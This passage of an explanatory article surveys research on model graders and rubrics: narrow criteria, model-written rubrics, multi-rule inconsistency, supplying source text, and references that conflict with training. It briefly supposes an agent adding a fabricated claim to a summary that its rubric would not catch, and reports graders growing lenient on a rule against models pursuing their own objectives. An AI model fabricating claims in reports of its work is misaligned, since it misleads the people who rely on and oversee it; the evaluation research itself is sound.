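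A narrow criterion contains only one claim. "Compares the two products and recommends one" contains two, so a report that compares the products without recommending either satisfies half of it, and the rubric needs a "partially satisfied" verdict. If the criterion is split in two, the grader can answer yes or no to each part. Some of the trouble with using three verdicts may therefore come from criteria that contain several claims.

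The criterion also has to state the claim in full. The one in the table includes the correct waiting times, whereas "Gives the correct waiting times" would leave the grader to find them. Stating the claim in full can also prevent false fails, because a grader that has to guess the requirements may reject a good output for lacking something that wasn't required.

The grader must be able to decide the claim from the material in its prompt. If it has only the report, it cannot check that "every cited source supports the sentence that cites it". It will either answer that it cannot tell, if the prompt allows this, or rely on what it learned in training, which brings back the shared errors that the rubric was supposed to avoid. *Rulers* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists verdicts without auditable evidence among the recurring failures of model graders, along with rubrics whose effect shifts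 with the wording of the prompt. When a criterion concerns a single fact, the grader can quote the sentence that settles it, and a person can check that quickly.

A criterion can meet all these conditions and still be wrong to include. An over-prescriptive criterion, such as one that demands a particular software library when any would do, is easy to judge but fails good work. For SWE Atlas, three experts independently audited each rubric, and Raghavendra and colleagues removed any criterion that at least two experts marked as invalid, ambiguous or over-prescriptive.

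Before ResearchRubrics, physicians had written criteria for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. A model grader checks replies in medical conversations against these criteria. Sharma and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.709 between that grader and the physicians, slightly below their own results with two verdicts. Physicians often disagree with one another about these conversations, which limits how high any grader could score.

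### Rubrics that models write

Writing 26 criteria by hand for every question is slow, and ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work. A model could write the rubric instead, and *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The benchmark uses 1,147 pairs of answers for which human preferences already existed. For each pair, annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, so that the criteria couldn't favour either answer. The grader then had to pick the better answer.

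On a random sample of 100 pairs, Zhang and colleagues had both people and a Gemini model choose with each kind of rubric.

| Who chose | Accuracy with human rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

With the generated rubrics, Gemini did little better than a coin toss, which would get 50%. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the lower figures is about 5 points, so the difference between people and Gemini on generated rubrics could be chance, but the falls of 31 and 29 points could not. The fault lay mostly in the generated criteria, because capable readers who tried to follow them also picked the wrong answer in four cases out of ten.

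The full benchmark gave similar results for newer and stronger graders.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, two of these graders picked the better answer less than half the time, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. The gap between human and generated rubrics is therefore probably smaller on everyday outputs, where appearance and quality more often go together.

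Extra computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time when it sampled four rubrics per question and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with eight.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The matching was strict, and a criterion that no annotator thought of isn't necessarily a bad one. But in some examples, a sensible-looking rubric reversed the verdict. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The generated rubric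 checked the arithmetic under assumed values, so it rewarded an answer that used an invented rate of 3% and failed the one that asked for the rate.

Having a model elaborate on human-written criteria can also make grading less accurate. When Sharma and colleagues had an LLM add qualifiers and examples to their criteria, macro F1 with two verdicts fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Short examples in the original criteria raised it, but only by one to three points.

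### Clearer wording and the wrong reading

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested a more careful form of automatic editing. Han and Kim split the rubrics of three benchmarks into 75 smaller criteria and had five graders from three companies apply them. Claude Opus 5.5 then reworded the criteria on which the graders disagreed most for clarity, adding examples if suitable ones existed. As a control, it edited an equal number of other criteria in the same way. Han and Kim used human ratings only at the end, to check the results.

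On SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts have rated, agreement among the graders rose after the edits from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a matched comparison, agreement was 0.074 higher after edits to the disputed criteria than after the control edits, so it mattered which criteria the model reworded. But the graders came no closer to the experts. The rank correlation between the graders' average score and the experts' was 0.501 before the edits and 0.494 after them (95% interval for the change, −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of chat replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

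Han and Kim's explanation is that an unclear criterion can be read in several ways. An editor without human ratings must pick one reading, and all the graders then follow it, even if the experts read the criterion differently. They suggest using disagreement to find the unclear criteria and a few human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

In their study, Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote a whole rubric once, under an instruction to add no new requirements, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. This suggests that the damage Sharma and colleagues found comes from the extra content rather than from a model choosing the words, though the comparison is loose because the datasets and models differ.

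Changing only a rubric's layout may not help much. In one experiment, presenting a SummEval rubric as a list of small criteria, with no other edit, slightly lowered the graders' agreement with one another and did not detectably improve their agreement with experts. The graders still gave one overall score after reading the whole list, so the experiment doesn't test whether judging each criterion separately would help.

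### Graders that depart from their own rubric

Even with human rubrics, the best graders on RubricBench were wrong about 15% of the time. Some pairs are debatable, but Zhang and colleagues also found graders that identified a broken requirement and then ignored it. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The grader noted that one answer didn't supply it, but chose that answer for its better explanation. Another rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The grader noted that both answers failed the NFL requirement, then counted the items each answer satisfied and chose the one with four out of five.

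In both cases the grader had to weigh the criteria and reach an overall decision itself. A program can do this instead. If the grader returns only a verdict for each criterion, and the program fails any output that fails a must-have criterion, a good explanation cannot make up for missing code. SWE Atlas works this way, with a separate yes or no for each item.

Judging narrow criteria one at a time doesn't help when the grader gets an individual verdict backwards. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested it on an invented conversation. The user had named the right desk at a clinic and said that no other information was needed, but the reply asked which desk it was. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the reply failed because it asked follow-up questions. It then recorded the criterion as met, adding that "met" meant the reply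 had failed. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply but gave no explanation, so the cause of its error is unclear.

The mistake is easy to understand, because "met" could mean that the reply had the property or that it passed. The same confusion can arise in any rubric with error criteria like those in ResearchRubrics, where "satisfied" means that the report contains the error. A rubric writer can reduce the risk by wording every criterion so that "yes" is the good outcome, and by testing each one on an obviously good and an obviously bad output. Han and Kim found their mistake through such a test before their main experiment.

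### One rule alone and the same rule among 57

Even when the criteria are narrow and a program combines the verdicts, a grader given the whole list in one prompt can miss a violation that it finds when given one rule alone. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton University tested this and gave an example in a December 2026 blog post. A parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the model replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it graded this reply against a single rule forbidding regulated advice, but found none when it graded the reply against a full set of rules that included this one.

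The experiment is in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026). Let C be a set of rules c₁ to c_K and s a conversation. The grader's verdict Y is 1 if it finds a violation, ½ if it is unsure and 0 if it finds none. One violation is enough to break the set, so the verdict on the set should equal the most severe verdict on any single rule. The grader is inconsistent on s when

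Y_C(s) ≠ max over i of Y_{cᵢ}(s)

where Y_C(s) comes from a prompt with all the rules and each Y_{cᵢ}(s) comes from a separate call. In the melatonin case the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The inconsistency rate is the share of conversations on which the two sides differ.

Liao and colleagues used 57 rules shortened from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Six graders (Olmo-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) applied the rules to 500 conversations. The researchers ran each call five times to average out random variation.

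The inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30%, depending on the grader, with two rules in the set to 40–80% with all 57. Showing the grader the full set significantly changed how often it found violations for 65–79% of the rules, and nearly all of these changes were towards leniency. The largest were often on style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational". But all six graders also became more lenient on some rules that the specification treats as absolute, including one that forbids a model from pursuing objectives of its own.

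The graders could combine verdicts correctly. In one version of the prompt, they had to write a verdict on each of the 57 rules before the overall verdict, which almost always followed from that list. But the verdicts in the list differed from those the same grader gave in separate calls. A developer who asks for a verdict per criterion in a single call therefore cannot assume that separate calls would produce the same ones.

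#### Which verdict is right

The inconsistency rate doesn't show which of the two verdicts is right, and these rules have no answer key. A grader given only the rule "Be concise and conversational" may fail a long answer to a question that needed one. If the grader is also given "Be thorough but efficient", that rule is a reason to accept the length. Liao and colleagues point out that courts similarly read one clause of a law in light of the others. Some of the violations found by judging rules like these in separate calls are probably false fails.

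The growth with the number of rules calls for similar caution. Suppose that, for each rule, a grader reports a violation in 2% of conversations when it judges the rule in a separate call but not when it judges the full set, and that these cases are independent across rules. At least one such case would then occur in about 4% of conversations with two rules and about 68% with 57 rules (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). A small, constant difference per rule could therefore produce much of the growth, even if a longer list never made the grader more lenient about any particular rule.

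Two other studies compared separate calls with human judgements. Han and Kim cite a 2026 analysis by Huynh and colleagues, in which a separate call for each criterion tended to bring graders' verdicts closer to people's. Liao and colleagues cite RubricEval, a 2026 benchmark in which separate calls gave better results than one call for all the criteria. These findings give some reason to think that separate verdicts are more accurate and not only stricter.

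Most of the 57 rules are also broad. "Be curious" and "Love humanity" are so open to interpretation that a grader can hardly avoid using the surrounding rules to interpret them. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* describes a related problem, in which a panel of models disagreed about more than half of the conversations on 20 of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The surrounding criteria should affect a grader's judgment much less on a criterion such as "gives the cost as £240,000", but the Princeton experiment didn't test criteria like that, so the size of the effect for them is unknown.

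#### Three attempts to reduce the inconsistency

Liao and colleagues tried changing the prompt, the grader and the rules. They compared three prompts: one simply asked for an overall verdict, one encouraged the grader to consider every rule, and one required a written verdict on each rule. Requiring a verdict on each rule reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. Adding the specification's ranking of the rules to the prompt improved three graders and made two worse.

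Training worked better. The researchers rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full set matched the most severe verdict the untrained model had given when judging each rule in a separate call. On new conversations, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The training changed 36.4% of the verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of those on single rules, so the model didn't reach agreement simply by becoming more lenient on single rules. Its reasoning about the full set also grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200. But the researchers chose the separate verdicts as the target, and they note that training in the other direction would be equally valid. If the separate verdicts contain false fails, the trained grader learns to repeat them.

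A system called RuleForge changes the rules. One copy of a model rewrites them to make them less ambiguous, while another looks for conversations on which they are still unclear. With the two best rule sets from ten runs, Gemma became consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations where it had been inconsistent, and became inconsistent on 4.0%. Both sets had gained rules about which other rules take priority and when exceptions apply. A person has to check such changes, because an automatic rewrite can make a rule set consistent by exempting cases that the people who wrote it wanted to forbid.

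### The cost of separate calls

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to write a clear rubric for each dimension of a task and grade each dimension with a separate, isolated grader. This is a compromise between grading all the criteria in a single call and making one call per criterion. The table below assumes 20 criteria of about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and a 10,000-token report that every call must include.

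| Set-up | Calls per report | Input tokens per report | Calls for 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader for all 20 criteria | 1 | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Five graders, with four criteria each | 5 | 52,000 | 5,000 |
| A separate call for each criterion | 20 | 202,000 | 20,000 |

Nearly all the cost of judging criteria one at a time comes from rereading the report for each call, so it matters most for long outputs, and research reports can run to 50,000 tokens. For short texts, the cost may be negligible. Han and Kim's evaluation made almost 130,000 calls about summaries and conversations, mostly to small models, and cost $237, or about 0.2 cents per call. At that price, 20,000 calls would cost less than $40.

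A developer can also save calls by checking the must-have criteria first and stopping at the first failure. This saves money only on outputs that fail, and the developer loses the full list of faults, which would help anyone revising the output.

Separate calls can also fail more good outputs. If all 20 criteria are mandatory, the grader has a TPR of 0.95 on each, and its errors are independent, a good output has a 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, probability of passing them all. To pass 90% of good outputs, the grader would need a TPR of about 0.995 per criterion. A single call with the whole list may hide this problem, because more lenient grading produces fewer false fails. A developer who moves to separate calls should measure the TPR again for whole outputs, and may have to make fewer criteria mandatory.

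### Faults that nobody wrote down

Suppose the agent had added to its summary of the bus trial that "most passengers wanted the scheme to continue", a claim found nowhere in the council's report. None of the five criteria concerns passengers' opinions, so the claim would not affect any verdict. If the agent also corrected the fraction and mentioned the passenger numbers, the summary would pass all five criteria despite the fabrication. Even the criterion about the fraction exists only because its author expected that an agent might miscalculate a percentage.

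On RubricBench's safety questions, the better answer was often a refusal, but the generated rubrics tended to check whether the answer did what the user asked. Graders that used these rubrics picked the better answer in 25–39% of cases, well below chance, because the rubrics led them to prefer the harmful reply. With human-written rubrics, which included the requirement to refuse, the tested graders were right 89–95% of the time.

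Rubric writers can add criteria for likely errors, as the experts behind ResearchRubrics did, and add more when they find new kinds of error. They can also include a broad criterion, such as "the summary makes no factual claim that the council's report does not support". This would catch the invented passengers, but the grader would have to find every claim in the summary by itself and compare each one with the council's report, so the report must be in its prompt.

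## One grader with and without the source text

In one example from RAGTruth, a public collection of model answers in which human annotators have marked the errors, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one contained a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly up to $400 or $500. The annotators marked the answer as contradicting its source.

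Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a grader three times whether the answer contained an error, without showing it the source passages, and each time it found none. This is understandable, because a careful assistant should admit when information is missing. When they added the passages to the prompt, the same grader flagged the answer and cited the price range.

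They ran the same comparison on several public datasets, changing only whether the prompt included the source record. The grader was the same in both cases and used the same rubric, which named the kinds of error to look for.

### An expensive grader without the source

The simplest of these tests used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. Half of the claims were supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each claim was supported, with and without seeing the document. Their balanced accuracy, which would be 0.5 for guessing, rose from 0.565–0.587 without the document to 0.775–0.795 with it.

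At list prices, Opus costs about 17 times as much as Gemini for input and 10 times as much for output. Without the document, the best and worst of the three graders differed by only 0.022 in balanced accuracy, while adding the document raised it by about 0.2.

Giving Gemini the document cut the share of supported claims it wrongly rejected from 43% to 15%. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.575 to 0.795. Together these figures imply that the share of unsupported claims it correctly rejected (TNR) rose from 0.58 to 0.74. Even with the document, Gemini accepted about a quarter of the unsupported claims.

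On RAGTruth, the graders had to quote the incorrect text. The test used 250 answers in which annotators had marked errors and 50 without any. F1 here combines the share of the marked text that a grader quoted with the share of its quotations that were marked.

| Grader | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
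| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus without the source text did worse than Gemini with it. But Opus gained the most from the source text, so a stronger grader may be worth its price once it has that text.

Without the source, the three graders flagged 73–80% of the text in error-free answers, compared with 25–57% when they had it. Other graders are too lenient without a reference. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 graders rated single responses, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale because most responses seem good in isolation. The results probably differ because a grader that has to list errors finds some, while one that has to give an overall rating is generous.

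### Why a stronger grader cannot recover a missing fact

Suppose that the assistant gives the same answer about the house extension in two situations. In one, the passages say nothing about prices, so the answer is right. In the other, they give the price range, so it is wrong. A grader without the passages receives exactly the same input both times. If it fails the answer with probability q in one situation, it also does so in the other. On this pair, its TNR is q and its TPR is 1 − q, so

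balanced accuracy = (q + 1 − q) / 2 = 0.5

The result is the same for any model, because q cancels out.

Kumar and colleagues state the general condition, which they adapt from work on control systems by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. Let w be the source record, y an output, a(y, w) the correct verdict on that output, and h(w) the part of the record that reaches the grader. The grader has enough information only if

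h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y

If an output should get different verdicts under two records, the grader's input must differ between those records. Under this condition, a developer can leave out any part of the record that could never change a verdict.

A grader can still score above 0.5 over a whole dataset, because it has learned something in training about which claims are likely to be true. If it has learned that builders usually quote a price per square foot, it may give a low score to a claim that three passages on the subject contain no figure. But its training data won't include the time a particular parcel left the depot or the entries in an agent's log from this morning. Kumar and colleagues also caution that the similar scores of three graders don't establish an upper limit. A model with wider knowledge might do better on claims about well-known facts.

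Checking an answer for internal contradictions doesn't replace checking it against the source either. When the researchers gave Gemini a tool that detects contradictions between statements within an answer, it found 30% of the marked errors, down from 65% without the tool. It also made fewer false complaints about answers with no marked errors, down from 12.4 to 4.3 per answer. The tool missed most of the errors because they contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer.

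A much smaller model can do well if it has the source. Kumar and colleagues built a grader from a program that links each claim in an answer to the evidence for it and DeBERTa, a model that only checks whether one statement follows from another. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini with the source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It is useful only when an answer keeps close to the wording of its source. On a set of summaries, which paraphrase more, it flagged 96% of the bad ones and 92% of the good ones.

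### How reliable the measurements are

The paper is a preprint from a company, Hosho. For part of the scoring, Kumar and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether an error that a grader described in its own words matched one that the annotators had marked. No person checked the model's decisions.

The choice of matching method can change the result. In a sample of 562 marked errors, the small model counted 366 (65%) as found by Gemini without the source and 514 (91%) with it. A stricter method, which checked only whether Gemini had quoted the right text, gave 95% without the source and 92% with it. Gemini scored so high without the source because it quoted so much of each answer that it was bound to include most of the errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring graders on the reasons they give, since a grader can easily flag the right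 text for the wrong reason.

After the main experiments, Kumar and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat a sample of the matching. It agreed with the small model on 92% of decisions without the source and 96% with it. On FRANK, a set of news summaries, Haiku credited Gemini with about 20 percentage points fewer errors, but the reduction was nearly the same with and without the source.

Before each experiment, the researchers wrote down what they expected and the threshold a result had to reach. They made 37 predictions with 83 clauses and tested 81 of the clauses. The result met the threshold for 32 of those and went in the predicted direction for 50. The researchers stored the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers cannot verify when they were written.

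The comparisons on LLM-AggreFact and in the F1 table above avoid the matching problem because they use the datasets' own labels and scoring rules. All six clauses about these comparisons met their thresholds, which is good evidence that the source matters more than the choice among these three graders. The evidence on how best to supply the source is weaker, since most of it comes from single runs with one grader.

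### Which parts of the source matter

Kumar and colleagues tested whether any plausible document would help by giving Gemini the source of a different RAGTruth answer, of about the same length. They also hid the true source among irrelevant documents.

| What Gemini received with the answer | Marked errors found | False accusations per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| The wrong source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
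| The true source | 92.3% | 7.5 |
| The true source and ten irrelevant documents | 87.3% | not reported |

With the wrong source, Gemini found more of the marked errors but also produced 69% more false positives. The researchers attribute this to Gemini flagging more text, with some of the flags happening to fall on real errors. A developer who measures only how many errors the grader catches could therefore mistake a retrieval fault that sends it the wrong document for an improvement. False positives do further damage if the generator revises its output in response to them.

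Ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, as long as the true source was there too.

Another experiment tested how much of the source Gemini needed to grade 166 RAGTruth answers to questions. This time it also received the question and a list of requirements defining what counted as an error.

| Form of the source | Marked errors found | False accusations per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
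| The three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Whole source in numbered sentences, with a citation required for each error | 92.2% | 2.88 |

Using only the nearest sentences, which made up 11% of the source, preserved 98% of the detection rate. When Gemini received everything except those sentences, it found 87.0% of the errors, but its false accusations nearly tripled. Without the relevant sentences, it could not confirm that correct statements were supported.

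Both the short version and the required citations missed the thresholds set in advance. The short version was supposed to produce no more false accusations than the whole source, but it produced more. Requiring citations was supposed to cut false accusations by a quarter, but it cut them by 14%. The sample contained only 33 error-free answers, so the fall from 3.36 to 2.88 false accusations per answer is a drop from 111 to 95 in total. Requiring citations takes little extra work and lets a person check each complaint, so it is worth doing even if the true effect is smaller. But citations can be wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work by Qian and colleagues in which graders accepted claims that the cited passage did not justify.

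In the same experiment, Gemini's whole gain in detecting errors, an average of 32 percentage points, came from seeing the source. Stating the requirements reduced false accusations the most, by an average of 3.59 per error-free answer. This is consistent with the case for narrow criteria, but it comes from a reanalysis done after the original prediction had failed.

#### Evidence in a linked document

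Selecting the sentences most similar to each claim works only if the evidence resembles the claim, and in law it often doesn't. *Beyond Case Law* uses South Korean fire regulations, where one provision often relies on a definition in another. One decree treats a floor as "windowless" if its openings cover no more than 1/30 of its area, but leaves the method of measuring that area to the Building Act's decree, which uses the centrelines of the walls. When a test question asks which definition applies, the correct answer is the centreline rule if the prompt includes both decrees, and "cannot be answered" if it includes only the first decree.

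That test was for models that answer questions, but a grader checking such an answer would need the same two documents. Ordinary search methods often fail to find them. For real questions to the fire agency, the better of two methods based on similarity of meaning placed only 54% of the relevant provisions among its first ten results. A developer should therefore follow the source's cross-references when shortening it, or use the whole source if the grader can handle it.

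#### Where the source helped little

Supplying the source barely raised Gemini's balanced accuracy on two kinds of output from another dataset, HaluEval. It rose from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and both differences could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Gemini couldn't use sources as long as those documents.

Length may not be the whole explanation, because Gemini did no better with a short selection of relevant sentences. In a separate run on the summaries, its balanced accuracy was 0.692 with the whole document and 0.680 with the selection, though the selection may have left out the evidence. Asking Gemini to restate the document before judging also made it less accurate (0.665, down from 0.700), although most of the restatements were faithful.

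Giving Gemini the source text lowered the share of marked errors it found by 7 percentage points in English-to-German translations and 11 in English-to-Russian ones. The researchers think the source led it to focus on differences in meaning rather than other faults. Across 49 categories of error, the source raised detection by an average of 21 points when the evidence for the error was entirely outside the output, and lowered it by an average of 10 when the evidence was entirely in the output. This pattern depends partly on the two translation sets, but it suggests that a grader checking only grammar or tone may do better without the source.

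### A reference summary beside the article

Developers often have a reference answer and may want to give it to the grader in place of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on FRANK, which contains news articles, a human-written reference summary of each article, and model-written summaries in which people marked errors. Gemini judged 632 sentences from 310 of the model-written summaries.

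| What Gemini received with the summary | Good sentences passed (TPR) | Bad sentences failed (TNR) | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 93% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 15% | 95% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 69% | 84% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 30% | 93% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Including the article in the prompt raised precision, the share of flagged sentences that contained an error, from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding the reference summary as well removed 82% of that gain. With both texts in its prompt, Gemini rejected 70% of the good sentences.

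For example, suppose a reference summary of the council's report on the bus trial from the previous section gives the waiting times and the cost but doesn't name the routes. A new summary correctly says that the trial covered routes 4 and 9. A grader that compares it with the reference finds nothing about routes and may reject the sentence as unsupported. The reference is only one of many good summaries, and it leaves out most of what the report contains.

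It is harder to explain why Gemini still made this mistake when it had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that two short summaries are easier to compare than a summary and a long article, but they didn't test this. The result was stable when they repeated the runs that used the reference, and under the stricter matching method, giving the grader only the reference was also no better than giving it nothing. But the result comes from one grader and one dataset, and the scores in the table depend on the small matching model.

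On questions with a single correct answer, the reference helped. For 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from HaluEval, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and the answer, 0.852 with the source text added, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead of the source. Providing both the source and the reference raised balanced accuracy by 0.051 over the source alone. Part of the improvement is expected, because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference. But Gemini also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference than with the source (88.2% against 85.0%).

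Many tasks fall between these extremes. Law exam essays, for example, have a model solution, but good essays can word the same analysis very differently. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark based on German public law exams, gives its three graders the case, the reference solution and the essay. To check how the graders use the scale, it also has them mark the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A grader that gives a high mark to the solution to a different case is rewarding legal style rather than the right analysis.

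### References that contradict what the grader has learned

A reference helps only if the grader follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. In one example, the original answer to a question about the best goalkeeper was Gianluigi Buffon. The researchers replaced it with either a plausible alternative, Jens Lehmann, or a random person's name from the same dataset. Each grader then marked one answer that named Buffon and one that named the replacement. The grader's task was to judge whether an answer matched the reference, so it should have passed the replacement and failed Buffon.

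The falls in accuracy were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Grader | Accuracy before and after a random swap | Accuracy before and after a plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

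Half of the answers matched the reference, so a grader that rejected every answer would score 50%. The most common mistake was rejecting an answer that matched, but that mistake alone can't explain Llama's score of 36.2%. Even if Llama rejected every matching answer, it must also have passed at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference.

Lee and colleagues found good evidence that these mistakes come from what the graders learned in training. Accuracy hardly fell when the wrong reference was the answer the grader would have given. It fell more when the wrong reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. On questions about facts that change quickly, where a grader's training is less useful, accuracy fell only a little.

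Changing the prompt helped only partly. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a more explicit instruction reduced the fall after random swaps from 48.7 percentage points to 34.1. Asking the model to reason step by step increased that fall to 66.2 points but reduced the fall after plausible swaps from 22.0 points to 17.8.

Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of model graders, but their results only partly support that claim. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost far less than the ordinary one. Most of the graders that failed badly are from 2024 and early 2025.

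It is also debatable whether a grader should accept a random name as the best goalkeeper. Someone whose reference answers contain mistakes might even prefer a grader that resists them. Resistance is more worrying when the reference is newer than the grader's training. For example, South Korea replaced its fire safety code in 2022, and *Beyond Case Law* notes that models often reproduce the old standards. A grader with the same outdated knowledge could reject a correct answer even with the new rule in its prompt. The risk is lower for a parcel's departure date, because the grader has learned nothing that could contradict the log. Lee and colleagues tested only short reference answers, so their results can't show how graders treat a source document that contradicts their training.

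A grader's own answer can interfere even without a reference. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini only the answers from HaluEval, without the questions, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, though they had expected it to fall. Gemini flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and only 20% when it didn't. The researchers think the question led Gemini to come up with its own answer and mark down anything different, but they can't confirm this because the two prompts also differed in wording.

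#### Questions the grader cannot answer

A reference is most valuable when the grader can't answer the question itself, because the grader is then less likely to overrule the reference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that, given a reference, models could accurately grade answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves, and showed no significant tendency to favour their own answers. A correct reference can therefore stop a grader from accepting a mistake it would have made itself.

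Testing a grader on questions it can't answer requires human verdicts to compare with the grader's. The datasets released with *No Free Labels*, a study of the limits of model graders without human grounding, include such verdicts for specialised questions. One question is to compare three accounting methods for reporting one company's stake in another. A grader that can't explain those methods has little basis for judging an answer unless someone supplies a correct one.

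### Correct answers that the reference omits

A grader that follows its reference closely also repeats its omissions. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied this with EVOUNA, a set of answers to general-knowledge questions, each labelled by comparison with a list of reference answers. They had people fact-check 400 answers. From these checks, they estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong are factually correct, but only about 4% of those marked right are factually wrong.

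Model graders that are given only the reference list repeat these mistakes. In an earlier sample of 624 answers, one such grader wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66. Graders with only the references gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, where 1 is fully correct, to 26 correct answers that the reference labels had marked wrong. Graders that also received facts from Wikipedia gave them average scores between 0.65 and 0.78.

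Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader, called FactForm, that marks an answer correct if it matches the reference, unless the answer also contains a serious factual error. If there is no match, the grader consults a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A model writes the search queries from the question alone, so that a wrong answer can't bias the search towards evidence that supports it. If the note isn't enough to decide, the grader uses its own knowledge. It fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the entries into a score.

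| Grader | Average score given to wrong answers | Average shortfall on correct answers | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference list only, right or wrong | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm has the lower overall error, but it gives nearly three times as much credit to wrong answers as the grader with only the references. Suppose these averages were rates of false passes and false fails, and 800 of 1,000 answers were correct. The grader with only the references would pass about 642 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and FactForm would pass about 734 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. Someone measuring how good a generator is would prefer FactForm. Someone who publishes every accepted answer might prefer the other grader, which would pass 92 fewer correct answers but also 10 fewer wrong ones.

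The advantage also depends on the references and the model. On answers that the reference labels marked correct, FactForm's error was 0.244, compared with 0.192 for the grader that saw only the list. When Feng and colleagues replaced the underlying model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm no longer had a lower overall error than the reference-based graders. It also cost about four times as much per answer, so they advise that it may not be worth using when the references are complete and up to date.

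## Grading an agent from its records instead of its final message

A grader that checks a summary needs the document being summarised. An agent's final message describes the agent's own work, so the grader needs a record of that work, which doesn't exist until the work is done.

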